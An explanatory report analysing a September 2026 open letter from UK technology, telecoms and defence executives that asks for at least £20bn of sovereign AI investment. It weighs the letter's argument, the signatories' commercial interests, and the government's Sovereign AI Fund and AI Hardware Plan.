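# The September 2026 open letter asking the UK government for £20bn of sovereign AI investment

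## The letter, its date and the meaning of sovereign AI

In late September 2026 executives from a group of technology, telecoms and defence firms signed an open letter asking the British government to back a five-year programme worth at least £20bn for AI infrastructure under British control. What they want is usually called sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can keep using and controlling without permission from another state or a foreign company. The letter was addressed to Andy Burnham, who had been prime minister for about ten weeks, and to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. Cosine, a small London company that makes AI models for writing software, coordinated it. The company was founded in 2022 and had raised just $8m from investors, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE*.

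The London business paper City AM reported the letter on 28 September. Its article, *'Resilience or reliance'* (Koopman, 2026), listed BT, Telefónica Tech, Leonardo, HPE, Kainos and Sopra Steria among the firms whose senior figures had signed. Two days later, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026) added PA Consulting and Cosine itself. The account of the letter's contents below relies on these two reports, which differ slightly even in the words they quote from it.

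At least four of these eight firms belong to groups based abroad: Telefónica Tech in Spain, Leonardo in Italy, Sopra Steria in France and the server and supercomputer maker HPE in the United States. If "sovereign" means British-owned, as people often assume, at least half the reported signatories would be foreign suppliers. BT, Leonardo and Telefónica Tech also have a commercial stake in the outcome, since Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) names them as partners in the British model Cosine is developing.

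### What the signatories asked for

Between them Koopman and Woollacott report the following requests. The government should:

- treat AI as "strategic national infrastructure", alongside other critical assets;
- back a five-year programme, worth at least £20bn, to establish British compute (the specialised chips and machines on which AI models train and run), with the power, data centres and networks to go with it, for government, defence, universities and strategic industry;
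- publish a Sovereign AI Capability Plan within 90 days;
- set up a cross-party strategy lasting ten years, so that companies can invest with more certainty;
- change planning law, energy policy, procurement and long-term contracts in ways that help AI firms;
- open a fast-track procurement route for sovereign AI that serves urgent national priorities;
- put money behind British models in areas such as cyber security, defence, science and public services;
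- make sure that critical infrastructure does not rely on a single AI model or a single technology stack, meaning the combination of hardware and software on which a service runs.

The 90 days run out on 27 December 2026, counting from 28 September. The plan and the ten-year strategy would cost very little, and a government could grant both while refusing the money. Planning and energy are relevant to a letter about AI because a data centre can't operate without a grid connection, and some British projects face a fifteen-year wait for one, as Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) point out in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*.

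Woollacott reports that the letter calls for the headline £20bn to come through public investment, procurement guarantees and co-investment. It is therefore not a request for £20bn of public cash, and each form of support would affect the public accounts differently.

With public investment, the government pays at the start, whereas a procurement guarantee is a promise to buy later. Suppose a company wants to build a data centre but has no customers yet, so no bank will lend to it. The government signs a contract to buy a fixed amount of computing each year once the machines are running, and the company borrows against that contract to build. The Treasury pays nothing until there is something to use, and may never pay if the project fails. The risk is that departments will need less computing than the contract specifies, leaving the taxpayer to pay for idle chips. Britain already has a small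 scheme of this kind. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kendall (2025) described a commitment of up to £100m to buy British AI hardware once it reaches a performance benchmark.

Co-investment puts public money into a project alongside private money, so the bill to the taxpayer could be well below £20bn. Kendall's letter also mentions a research programme that aims to draw in £1.5bn of private spending with £500m of public funds, a ratio of three to one. The government would put in £5bn if the whole £20bn were co-investment at that ratio and the private share counted towards the total, and £20bn if it were all public investment. It is unclear from the reported terms what mix the signatories want, or whether they count private money in the total.

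Accounts differ even on the headline figure, which Woollacott gives as "at least" £20bn and Koopman as "more than" £20bn. The difference in pounds matters little, but in both versions £20bn is a minimum.

The signatories wrote to a new government that had not yet fixed its spending. Keir Starmer had resigned on 22 June, and Andy Burnham took office in the week of 20 July. That month, Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) described reduced reliance on American technology as reportedly "an emerging strand of Burnham's thinking". Just before Burnham took office, more than 260 founders, investors and technology leaders sent him a letter titled "Rebuild Britain", organised by two industry bodies, Startup Coalition and Founders Forum Group. According to Prolific North's *Andy Burnham urged to ‘back British tech’* (2026), they wanted changes to tax and investment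 rules, more capital from pension funds, a less obstructive approach to regulating AI and "real procurement spend" on British technology. Their proposals were for start-ups in general, while the September letter is mostly about infrastructure. The autumn Budget was still to come on 28 October, a month after the September letter, when the trade body UKAI called on ministers to include plans for AI sovereignty in it (Woollacott, *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*, 2026).

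### The layers of an AI system, and four senses of "sovereign"

An AI service has several layers, and a country can control some of them without controlling others. An official who uses an AI assistant to summarise case files, for example, sees the application, which accepts the files and displays the summary. The application passes the text to a model, a very large set of numbers that a developer has adjusted in training until the model produces useful text. The model runs on machines that a cloud operator manages and rents out. Those machines stand in a data centre, which needs land, cooling and a large, steady supply of electricity. The machines contain AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these, and factories in Taiwan make the most advanced ones.

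Foreign firms are strong at nearly every layer. In a briefing for a July debate on technology and national sovereignty, the House of Lords Library (2026) reported that the American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google held almost two thirds of the world cloud market in 2025. It also noted that 44 of the 50 companies on a *Forbes* list of the most promising private AI companies had their headquarters in the United States and one in Britain.

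A refusal at any layer can eventually deprive the official of the summary, but some refusals take effect faster than others. A model developer or cloud operator can stop serving a customer within hours. A country that can no longer buy chips can keep using the ones it has, so the effects appear as those chips age or its needs grow. The phrase "dependence on foreign AI" is therefore too vague to be much use unless the speaker specifies the layer.

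They also need to say what they mean by "sovereign", which is a bigger problem because the word has at least four senses in the British debate.

It can mean that a British company or the British state owns the model or the machines. The call for British models uses this sense. It is the most intuitive of the four senses but not obviously the most useful, since a British-owned application may run on a rented American model in an American cloud. Ownership can also change. Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and according to the Lords Library, a committee of peers warned in November 2025 that Britain risked becoming an "incubator economy" whose young companies keep moving abroad.

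Sovereign AI can mean location, with the machines and the data kept in the country. The large American cloud companies offer this when they sell "sovereign" services in Europe, guaranteeing that customers' data will be stored in European data centres. Location is easy to check, and it gives a government some control, because a government can regulate, inspect and if necessary seize what is within its borders.

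Sovereignty can also mean legal control, because a machine in Britain may belong to a company that must obey a foreign government. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets the US government require US-based companies to hand over data they hold, even outside the United States. In June 2025 Microsoft France's legal director, Anton Carniaux, told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French consent. In March 2026 a British minister told Parliament that the technology department had made no central assessment of the Act's implications for government data, but pointed to an earlier assessment of American access laws for certain data transfers.

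The CLOUD Act only concerns disclosure, however, and much of the worry in Westminster is that a foreign power could stop a service. In a Commons debate on 10 March 2026, a member of the science and technology committee suggested defining sovereign technology as "something that a foreign power could not switch off" (Hansard, 2026). The MP had in mind the International Criminal Court, whose chief prosecutor lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions. (Microsoft has said that it never suspended its services to the court.) Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, did not want to get "too bogged down" in definitions but agreed that control matters. The MP's test is good but incomplete. It is also stricter than it looks, because hardly any country would pass it if it were applied to the whole stack, including the supply of new chips.

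The remaining sense is the ability to switch supplier. On this view, it does not much matter who owns a system as long as the customer can leave. Onwurah's committee has described what prevents leaving, including the cost of getting out of long contracts, technical complexity, proprietary technology and data in formats that other systems cannot easily read. The signatories need this sense of sovereignty when they ask that no critical infrastructure rely on a single model or stack. Having two suppliers under the same government helps with price or a technical failure, but an export order can stop both. In June 2026 the United States restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a customer with contracts with both companies had less protection than it appeared.

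A system can be sovereign in one of these senses but not in another. Isambard-AI, the publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol, is British by ownership, location and law, but it runs on about 5,400 Nvidia chips. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anybody can download, may come from a Chinese company and still run on a secure machine in Britain, where its maker cannot withdraw it. Isambard-AI is plainly more British, but the Chinese model is just as well protected against being shut off from abroad.

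The letter, as reported, draws on all four senses of sovereignty. "Sovereign British" compute suggests location and perhaps ownership, and the demand about single models concerns switching. The signatories' central warning, that countries without these capabilities become dependent on "decisions, infrastructure and operating conditions determined elsewhere", is about control. It is reasonable to want all four, but a policy can achieve one without the others. If an American company built data centres in northern England with British public money, the programme would deliver location without ownership and leave legal control in doubt. Allowing only British-owned firms to bid would secure ownership, but it would also exclude some of the companies whose executives signed.

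### The government's answer to a request for a definition

When Liz Kendall appeared before the science and technology committee as technology secretary in December 2025, nine months before the letter, MPs asked her how the UK defines sovereign AI capability, what state that capability was in and how to measure and track it. In a written reply on 18 December, Kendall described sovereign capability as making sure that Britain has "what it needs to become a global leader in AI". She said the country needs domestic infrastructure to develop and deploy AI systems, and needs to help promising British AI companies grow and compete with incumbents. The rest of the reply lists spending commitments and appointments, chiefly the Sovereign AI Unit, which is backed by up to £500m.

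This definition is vague because it relies on "what it needs", which is what the committee was asking about. Kendall did not say whether a sovereign capability must be British-owned, located in Britain or beyond the reach of foreign law, nor which layers matter most. Infrastructure has to be "domestic", which suggests location, but it is unclear whether a data centre in Britain that an American firm owns and runs would count.

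A more basic difficulty is that leadership in AI does not guarantee secure access to it, or vice versa. Britain could become a global leader in AI for drug discovery, for example, while its hospitals and ministries ran entirely on models that Washington could withdraw. A country with no significant AI companies could run downloaded models on its own machines and be safe from withdrawal, though it might still fall behind. Kendall's sentence is about leadership, whereas the MP who spoke of switching off, and the signatories when they speak of dependence, are mostly concerned with secure access.

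Kendall did not provide the requested measure either. Elsewhere in the same letter, she said the department would judge access to growth capital partly by the number of life sciences companies in the FTSE 350, the number worth more than £10bn and the number of stock market flotations. For sovereign AI she gave no such indicators and no assessment of the current position, only the sums committed. Spending is a poor substitute because it can rise while dependence also rises. A month earlier ai@cam (2025), the University of Cambridge's AI programme, had argued that this was happening, with the government investing in infrastructure and research while public institutions bought AI services from foreign providers, so that "public spending entrenches the dependencies" that a sovereign AI strategy ought to reduce.

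Narayan has since given a more precise definition, in evidence to a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that the Lords Library quotes. Narayan defined AI sovereignty as a state's ability to have "strategic leverage" over the technology, enough to secure "ongoing access to critical inputs" and to protect its wider economic and security objectives. The state would get this leverage by holding enough of the critical inputs, especially chips, by buying from a range of suppliers to bargain effectively, and "ultimately to build British". Unlike Kendall's definition, this one covers continued access, and it treats ownership as a means to leverage and the last step towards it. But leverage comes in degrees, and the definition doesn't specify how much would be enough, or how anyone could find out before a crisis.

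It did not become the government's agreed definition either. When asked in March whether the department was working on a common definition for itself and the rest of government, Narayan (2026), in *Government Departments*, called the area complex and evolving, with "no single internationally agreed definition". That is true, but a government can still adopt its own.

The minister and at least one signatory firm seem to agree that sovereignty does not require owning every layer of the stack. Narayan argued this at an event in June, and Matt Harris, who runs HPE in the UK and Ireland, made the same point, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. Harris argued that Britain will not outspend the largest cloud companies but can out-strategise them. The dispute over the £20bn is therefore mainly about how much capacity is enough, at which layers, and who should pay for it, rather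 than about whether Britain should make everything itself.

Parliament's science and technology committee called in May 2026 for a definition of sovereignty across the public sector and a strategy stating where sovereign capability matters most, and in July for an "over-arching plan", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). Judging by its title, the Capability Plan in the September letter is a similar proposal. Ministers have so far declined to list the country's sovereign capabilities or define their ambitions, for reasons of national security, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. If they published a list of the systems Britain cannot do without, a hostile state could use it to decide where to apply pressure, and a supplier could use it to decide when to raise prices. This is a reason to keep the list secret but not to withhold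 a definition, because ministers could say whether "sovereign" requires British ownership, or only British legal control, without naming any systems.

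## The signatories' case for a £20bn programme

"AI is now a question of national capability," the signatories wrote, in a passage that Woollacott quotes. Countries with reliable compute, secure ways to deploy AI, "strategic models" and effective procurement will, they argued, have more resilience and influence. Nobody could get from those sentences to a sum of money without several further steps. With the steps supplied, the argument looks like this:

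1. AI is becoming an input to defence, finance and public services, which would suffer badly if they lost it.
2. Access to AI depends on compute, models and contracts that foreign companies and governments control.
3. Capacity under British control would limit the damage if they withheld access.
4. Private investors will not pay for enough of this capacity, because much of the benefit goes to people who pay them nothing.
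5. The government can get it built at a reasonable cost by funding part of it and promising to be its first customer.
6. So the government should do this, on a scale of at least £20bn over five years.

The signatories don't state premises 4 and 5 in the quoted passages, but their argument depends on both. Without them, the first three premises show only that somebody should build British capacity, which could be the banks rather than the government.

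Premise 1 is plausible as a forecast, but it doesn't fit some of Cosine's own customers. Alistair Pullen, the company's chief executive, says that the American coding tools Cursor and Claude Code are "legally off the table for a lot of our customers", according to Tech.eu's *Cosine goes from benchmark leader to cornerstone of UK sovereign AI strategy*. Firms that handle classified code are often not allowed to send it to a server that a foreign company manages. A foreign government can't cut these firms off from a service they were never allowed to use. They lack good AI of any kind, whereas a bank that already runs its fraud checks on an American model has something to lose, and this difference matters for deciding who should pay.

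Premise 2 has support beyond the signatories from Dame Chi Onwurah, whose committee of MPs has nothing to sell. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports that she warned in July that Britain could find its access "cut off at the whim of its partners".

### Why investors might not pay for resilience

The economic argument can be shown with invented figures. Suppose a bank uses an American model to screen payments for fraud, and could keep a British system on standby for £10m a year. The bank multiplies the loss it would suffer if it were cut off from the model by the chance of that happening, and gets an expected loss of £6m a year, so it doesn't buy the standby system. But if the bank's payments stop, shops lose sales, employees are paid late and other banks wait for money they are owed. If those expected losses come to £15m a year, nobody buys the standby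 system even though it is worth £21m a year to the country and costs £10m.

Economists call this a market failure. Competition makes it worse, since a rival that skips the standby system can charge its customers less. An investor who builds standby capacity before finding customers has the same problem, because most years are normal and the machines would earn little in them.

Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model* (2026) compares dependence on foreign AI with reliance on a single energy supplier or on foreign-controlled communications. Britain has dealt with both problems. The government runs auctions that pay power stations to be available when electricity is short, and households and businesses cover the cost through their bills. In 2020, ministers ordered telecoms operators to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their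 5G networks by the end of 2027. The operators paid for this themselves, and BT put its own cost at about £500m.

Even if premise 4 is true, it doesn't follow that the Treasury should pay for the programme. Financial regulators already require banks to show that their important services can survive disruption. They could also require banks to show that they can survive the loss of their AI supplier, and the banks and their customers would then bear the cost. However, a bank can only buy a standby system if somebody has built one.

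Premise 4 is a narrow argument about resilience, and investors seem quite willing to pay for ordinary computing. In June, *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (Blackman, 2026) reported nearly £4bn of private commitments in Britain from the American chip designer AMD and the cloud company Nebius. The British cloud firm Civo plans 40 small data centres around the country (Woollacott, 2026, *Civo unveils first of 40 planned edge data center sites across UK*). There may even be too much capacity of some kinds. *Inside the reality of Britain’s data centre boom* (Alexander, 2026) mapped the sector and found that much of the existing capacity is unused.

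Alexander also found that American technology giants are taking over, which gives the signatories their best reply. The market is supplying Britain with computing but not with control over it, as premise 4 would lead us to expect, because private investors build what customers will pay for, and customers don't pay extra for a public benefit. But this reply also reduces the amount the government should spend. If a data centre under British control costs a tenth more than one under foreign control, the market failure justifies a subsidy only for the extra tenth, and the customer should pay for the rest.

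The argument also doesn't apply equally to every customer. A defence contractor that can't legally use American coding tools would keep most of the benefit of a British one, so it has good reason to pay for it. When the customer is a ministry or a hospital, the government is the buyer, and it can pay for reliability as it would for any other feature.

Estimates of the wider public benefit are scarce. Digitalisation World's *BT business launches UK sovereign services portfolio* cites a report by the consultancy Assembly Research, which estimated that fewer and milder cyber incidents could save the UK economy around £632m a year. That is less than a sixth of the programme's average of £4bn a year. The comparison is rough, because a cyber attack is a different harm from a cut-off and the savings could continue after the five years. But the firms that suffer attacks bear a good part of those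 losses themselves and would pay something to avoid them.

### How a procurement guarantee raises private money

As first customer, the state would assure lenders of a buyer before anything exists. The following figures, again only illustrative, show how much public money this would put at risk.

A company wants to build a data centre for £100m. Its shareholders will put in £40m, and it asks a bank to lend the other £60m over seven years at 7% interest. Repayments would be about £11m a year, and power, staff and maintenance would cost another £6m, so the company needs about £17m a year before its shareholders earn anything. It has no customers, and the bank turns it down.

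The government then signs a contract to buy £20m of computing a year for seven years, starting on the day the machines work. The company now has £20m a year coming in from a customer that will certainly pay, against £17m going out, so the bank lends the money and the company builds. The Treasury has spent nothing so far, and the company can sell whatever capacity the government hasn't bought.

In this example, the government has promised £140m to get £100m of building, although supporters describe such a guarantee as a small public commitment that brings in a lot of private money. The guarantee costs nothing extra if departments would have spent £20m a year on computing anyway. If they need only £12m worth, the taxpayer wastes £8m a year, or £56m over the seven-year contract. The price of computing also tends to fall as better chips arrive, so a price fixed for that long will probably look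 high by the end.

The government can limit its exposure by promising to buy only what other customers don't. If they spend £15m a year, it pays the remaining £5m, which comes to £35m over seven years, and the full £100m of private money is still invested. This version makes guarantees attractive. But the bank lent against the full £20m, so the government has to be ready to pay that much in any year when the other customers leave. They are most likely to leave together in a downturn, when the Treasury is also short of money.

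Britain recently used a related device, a loan guarantee. The National Wealth Fund, a state-owned investor, gave the Scottish data centre company DataVita a £202m guarantee, which enabled about £300m of loans for two data centres in North Lanarkshire, according to Telecompaper's *DataVita secures GBP 300 mln for data centres*. The fund pays the lenders if DataVita can't, and the public gets no computing in return. Not all of the £300m was private, because the lenders included the publicly owned Scottish National Investment Bank. If £20bn of borrowing needed guarantees in the same proportion, the public would guarantee about £13.5bn of it.

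A first customer can also withdraw. Microsoft was to have been the anchor tenant, the large customer whose contract supports the financing, at a data centre that the British company Nscale was building in Loughton, Essex. DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex* reports that Microsoft withdrew after the project ran late. The signatories could fairly cite Loughton as a reason to have a more patient customer. But a government facing the same delay would also want a right to leave, and the easier it is for the customer to leave, the less a bank will lend against the contract.

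Ministers accept the principle of using public procurement to support British AI companies. The UK Government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* includes "creating early markets through procurement" among the steps that are supposed to help British chip companies grow. A separate competition offers £100m to British AI companies that can improve public services, and Narayan pointed out when launching it that the state already "spends billions" on procurement every year (UK Government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*). The signatories are asking for about 200 times the competition's £100m, although their figure may include private money.

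### Why the firms want ten years and every party

A loan like the one in the example runs for seven years from the day the data centre opens, and the centre has to be built first. The next general election is due by August 2029, so any lender to a project that starts now has to consider what a different government would do with it.

The supercomputer planned for Edinburgh shows why the signatories worry. A Conservative government announced it in 2023. Labour took office in July 2024 and within weeks shelved the £800m project, saying its predecessors had never set the money aside. In 2025 Labour revived it with up to £750m, and it is now part of the compute strategy that Blackman describes. A company that had hired engineers or reserved land because of the first announcement would have lost money, even though both parties ended up backing the project.

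A change of prime minister can also unsettle plans. Keir Starmer announced roughly £400m for specialist AI chips at London Tech Week in June 2026, as The Next Web reported, and resigned two weeks later. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, the journalist Rowland Manthorpe wrote that Starmer's likely successor, Burnham, and his team were not ignoring AI but did not see it as a priority in itself.

Power takes the longest to secure. Some projects wait fifteen years for a grid connection, so even a ten-year strategy would end before they opened. Some companies are trying to get round the problem themselves, including the energy supplier Fuse, which is moving into data centres and betting that controlling its own electricity supply will let it build faster, according to *Fuse takes on UK AI power crisis* (Koopman, 2026).

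A cross-party strategy would probably help less than a contract. A new government can drop a strategy on its first day without paying anything, but it owes compensation if it breaks a signed contract. An investor with a seven-year purchase contract therefore already has most of the certainty it needs. A non-binding agreement between the parties would still be worth having on matters that no contract covers, such as planning rules, the order in which projects get grid connections, and whether there will be a second round of purchases.

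### What the signatories stand to gain

Cosine has the most direct interest. Pullen founded it with Yang Li and Sam Stenner, and it went through the American start-up programme Y Combinator. It raised $8m from investors including Lakestar, SOMA Capital and Gaingels. Its coding system can run entirely on a customer's premises without an internet connection, and handles more than 38 programming languages, including old ones such as COBOL and Fortran that British banks and defence systems still use. Tech.eu reports that Cosine already works with organisations involved in the nuclear deterrent.

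The state is already one of Cosine's main backers. In April 2026 the Sovereign AI Fund chose Cosine for its first group of companies and gave it 500,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) on Isambard-AI, equivalent to using the whole machine for about four days. Tech.eu values the award at "millions of pounds", which implies at least £4 per GPU-hour. The fund also has an option to invest in Cosine's next funding round. If it invests, the government will own shares in the company that organised the letter, while also supplying its compute and perhaps buying its products.

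The timing would also suit Cosine, which aims to finish its model, Lumen Sovereign, by the end of 2026, when the signatories want the Sovereign AI Capability Plan. If ministers kept to that timetable and the plan favoured British models, Cosine would have one to sell when departments started looking. None of this is improper. The large institutions helping to design Lumen Sovereign have signed memoranda rather than contracts, so Cosine badly needs paying customers and has reason to favour a fast-track procurement route.

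BT already sells sovereign computing. It launched a platform in December 2025 that stores and processes customers' data in Britain, and in April 2026 it agreed with Nscale to put up to 14 megawatts of AI data centres on three BT sites, as Reuters' *UK's BT and Nscale team up to build 14MW of AI capacity* (2026) reports. The sites will extend the platform for public sector and business customers. BT, Nscale and Nvidia also belong to the UK Sovereign AI Industry Forum, which works with ministers on AI infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *BT, Nscale, and Nvidia announce UK sovereign AI partnership*.

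The other firms would benefit less visibly. HPE built Isambard-AI and would expect to bid for any machine like it. Kainos, a Belfast software company, builds digital services for government departments and the NHS. Sopra Steria runs payroll and other back-office work for much of the public sector. PA Consulting advises departments, and a ten-year strategy would create a lot of work for consultants. Leonardo builds military helicopters in Somerset, and Telefónica Tech sells cloud and cyber security services. All of them would have some chance of winning work from a £20bn programme, and most already know how to sell to the government, which new companies often find difficult.

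### Foreign owners and British sovereignty

Five of the eight firms are foreign-owned: HPE, Leonardo, Telefónica Tech, Sopra Steria and PA Consulting, in which the American engineering company Jacobs has held a majority since 2021. Leonardo's largest shareholder is the Italian state, with about 30%. The largest shareholder in BT, which most people would call British, is the Indian group Bharti, with about a quarter of the shares. BT's sovereign platform relies on the American companies Nvidia and Rackspace, according to TelcoTitans' *BT commissions Nscale, Rackspace to advance UK ‘sovereign’ AI ambitions*.

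A rule that every supplier must be British-owned would therefore exclude most of the signatories. The EU has proposed something close to such a rule for itself. Its planned cloud law defines sovereignty by EU ownership and control, a definition not yet tested in practice (Stan, 2026, *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada*). Leonardo, Telefónica Tech and Sopra Steria would probably meet that definition, and BT, Kainos and Cosine would not. This would be particularly awkward for Cosine, whose July request for input says it hopes to see its model, Lumen Sovereign, used "across the UK, Europe and beyond" (Cosine, 2026), because a French ministry would have to class the model as foreign.

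Britain would do better to look at what each supplier does than to copy the European rule. HPE sold Britain a supercomputer, which the University of Bristol now runs. An American order could stop HPE from sending spare parts, but the machine would carry on working for some time. If HPE ran the machine itself and rented it out by the hour, the same order could end the service at once. It therefore matters much more whether the company that operates a system is foreign-owned than whether the company that built it is. A government that wanted sovereign computing could specify in its contracts who holds the passwords and who can take over if the supplier has to stop.

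### Do the people who run critical systems know best?

The signatories may be lobbying for contracts and still be right about the danger of losing an AI supplier. People who run telephone networks, banks and defence systems know better than any outsider which parts would fail if that happened.

This is true of operators, but the press reports mostly name suppliers. Woollacott writes that executives from defence, financial services and critical infrastructure firms were behind the letter, yet no bank is among the eight companies named. BT runs critical infrastructure and Leonardo makes defence equipment, but the others mainly sell technology or advice. The operators with most to lose are instead partners in Lumen Sovereign, including Babcock, BAE Systems, HSBC, Lloyds and NatWest. The London Stock Exchange Group has also joined, though its *Accelerating trusted AI adoption* (2026) commits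 it only to the design phase.

These customers' statements are better evidence than the suppliers', because a customer has no reason to exaggerate how much it needs to buy. Peter Passaro, who directs AI and data at Babcock, said the company was "proactively looking to source sovereign AI tooling" (Cosine). That supports the claim that demand exists, but it also suggests that Babcock would pay for such tools, which rather weakens the case for a subsidy. NatWest's head of AI was more cautious and spoke of working with partners "in the UK and overseas". Operators may know which of their systems are fragile, but they can't work out from that what a national programme should cost. The signatories, as reported, gave no calculation for the £20bn.

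A fair test of each demand is whether it would still be worth granting if every contract went to firms that hadn't signed. The Capability Plan, which is much the same as what MPs have asked for, passes easily. So does the rule that critical infrastructure should not rely on a single model or stack. That rule would even hurt suppliers, because a department that ran everything on Lumen Sovereign would break it. Faster planning decisions and grid connections would help anyone who builds, including Amazon and Microsoft, so the public would gain computing but not necessarily control over it.

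The fast-track procurement route is harder to judge. Everybody gains if it is quick because officials decide sooner, but if it is quick because fewer firms may bid, the likely winners are companies that already supply the government, several of which signed the letter. Funding for British models also fits Cosine's own interests, although an open competition with published test results would partly address that. The part of the £20bn that buys computing departments need anyway, on terms that keep it running in a cut-off, would be worth paying whoever won the work, but the signatories have not shown how large that part is.

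## The government's case for selective investment

Ministers share the signatories' worry about depending on foreign AI. They want to back a limited number of British companies and technologies, in the hope of gaining bargaining power, and keep buying the rest from abroad. According to the University of Bristol, Narayan argued at London Tech Week in June 2026 that Britain needs enough leverage to make its own choices about the technologies that matter for national security, economic progress and human dignity.

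Kendall, then technology secretary, was more explicit about what Britain would leave to others. She wrote in the foreword to the AI Hardware Plan, which the UK Government published on 8 June, that "we will not seek to replicate every part of global supply chains." Britain would seek "strategic leverage" in the areas most critical to its future and keep working with established global suppliers. Oliver Ilott, the senior official responsible for AI, told another audience that week that he wanted Britain to be the easiest country in which to deploy overseas models.

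This policy took shape under Starmer, but it is still the best guide to the government's view of the letter's argument, because Burnham has kept Narayan as AI minister and his chancellor, John Healey, has put more money into the same schemes.

### How leverage is supposed to work

A country has leverage over a supplier when the supplier, or its government, would lose something by refusing to sell. If American data centres relied on a British-designed chip that nobody else could match, Washington could still order American companies to stop serving Britain, but it would have to consider what Britain might withhold in return. Britain would have this leverage even if it owned no data centres or models.

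The signatories want capacity that would keep working after a cut-off, which would reduce the harm. Leverage also reduces the expected damage, but does so by making a cut-off less likely. If a cut-off costing £1bn has a one-in-ten chance of happening each year, halving either the cost or the chance saves £50m a year on average.

Leverage and standby capacity fail in different ways. If leverage doesn't prevent a cut-off, it may help ministers negotiate an early end, but hospitals would have nothing to run their software on in the meantime. Leverage is also a poor defence against decisions that have little to do with Britain. The American order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals in general from Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing them from everybody. Standby capacity would have helped in that case, but it costs money even in years without a cut-off.

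Ilott's aim makes the government's task harder. British firms gain from early access to the world's best models, and excluding those models to become independent would be expensive. But each ministry or bank that builds on an American model increases what Britain would lose if it were cut off, so the country needs more leverage each year to stay as safe as it was.

Access is only one of the government's reasons for wanting British AI. In *24 Months*, an article written after the June plan, Kendall gave two others. She wrote that Britain invented a good deal of earlier technology, but the companies behind it sold early or moved abroad, so the profits and tax revenues went elsewhere. Her department was also finding it hard to make social media safer for children because none of the big platforms had developed in Britain. These are reasons for growing companies, which is a different aim from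 secure access. On security, she wrote that a country which can't operate and test advanced AI for itself has left part of its defence to others, which is close to the signatories' own argument.

### The Sovereign AI Fund

The government's main tool for growing companies is the Sovereign AI Fund, which has up to £500m to invest in British AI start-ups. The money comes from the 2025 spending review, which set investment budgets up to 2029-30. At the launch on 16 April, Kendall said an independent investment committee would decide which companies to back, "free from political interference" (*Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, 2026).

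The fund buys shares, as a private venture capital firm would. Its first investment was in Callosum, a London company whose software lets AI models run across different types of chip, and it has also backed Ineffable Intelligence. By the launch it had signed five agreements giving it a right of first refusal to buy shares when a company next raises money. It offers help that a private investor can't, such as visa decisions within one working day and free time on public supercomputers.

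The fund will also pay the legal fees of a start-up that wants to become a British limited company. A company can have its founders and staff in London but an American parent, often because American investors prefer it. Darling (2026), in *Who owns the future?*, used freedom of information disclosures to show that more than a third of the companies the fund had backed were US-owned. On Narayan's view of sovereignty this isn't necessarily a failure, since engineers and know-how in Britain could still provide leverage. But it weakens Kendall's argument that the returns should stay in Britain, and an American parent is subject to American law.

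Kendall defended the fund by arguing that it has to take risks. "Some of its bets will fail," she wrote, promising to keep backing the team when they did. She cited the precedent of Inmos, a chip company that the Callaghan government financed in the 1970s. Inmos helped to create the chip industries of Bristol and south Wales, and some of its engineers later helped build Arm, now Britain's most valuable company.

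Inmos is a good precedent for risk-taking but a bad one for keeping companies in British ownership. The state sold its stake in 1984 to a British company, which later sold Inmos to a Franco-Italian one. The Japanese group SoftBank bought Arm in 2016, and Arm's shares now trade in New York. Britain kept skilled people, which is probably the most an early-stage fund can count on. Kendall calls Inmos a "procurement decision", but the government was an investor in the company, not its customer.

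The committee's independence protects the fund from ministers who want to rescue a factory in a marginal seat, but it also means ministers can't easily direct the fund towards resilience. A committee looking for companies that will grow quickly has little reason to choose one that keeps a hospital's standby system running.

### Free time on public supercomputers

Companies the fund supports can apply for free computing time on the AI Research Resource, a group of public machines that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge. For some start-ups this is worth more than an investment, because they keep all their shares and can use machines they could not otherwise afford. Prima Mente, for example, is using Isambard-AI to build biological models for research into Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease.

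Demand is high. In June the government doubled the compute available to these companies, after receiving more than 200 applications in three months for a total of over 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI's roughly 5,400 chips could supply about 47 million GPU-hours a year running continuously, so the applicants requested about seventeen months of the whole machine's capacity. Cosine's award of 500,000 hours is less than 1% of the hours requested.

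These figures overstate the shortage somewhat, because start-ups request more computing time when it is free. A start-up that would pay for 50,000 hours may well request 300,000. Still, Isambard-AI also serves university researchers, and doubling the start-ups' share doesn't add any chips. Other users will get fewer hours unless the extra ones come from idle time or from Zenith, which opened that same month.

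### What the £1.1bn hardware plan contains

The largest of the government's programmes is the AI Hardware Plan, with a headline of "over £1.1 billion". Readers who add up the sums in the announcements will get a much larger number, because several of them sit inside one another. Counted once each, the parts are:

- £750m for a new national AI supercomputer, due in 2030, of which £400m will buy specialised chips;
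- up to £150m from the state-owned British Business Bank for a venture fund that invests in chip companies;
- £120m for chip research and testing;
- £80m for training engineers and chip designers;
- £18m for research into hardware security.

These come to £1,118m. The £400m for chips consists of a £150m advance commitment to buy new designs and £250m for later purchases. The advance commitment is separate from the Business Bank's money, which is also £150m. A second £750m is for a supercomputer in Edinburgh that will mostly run scientific simulations. That machine is outside the plan, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*.

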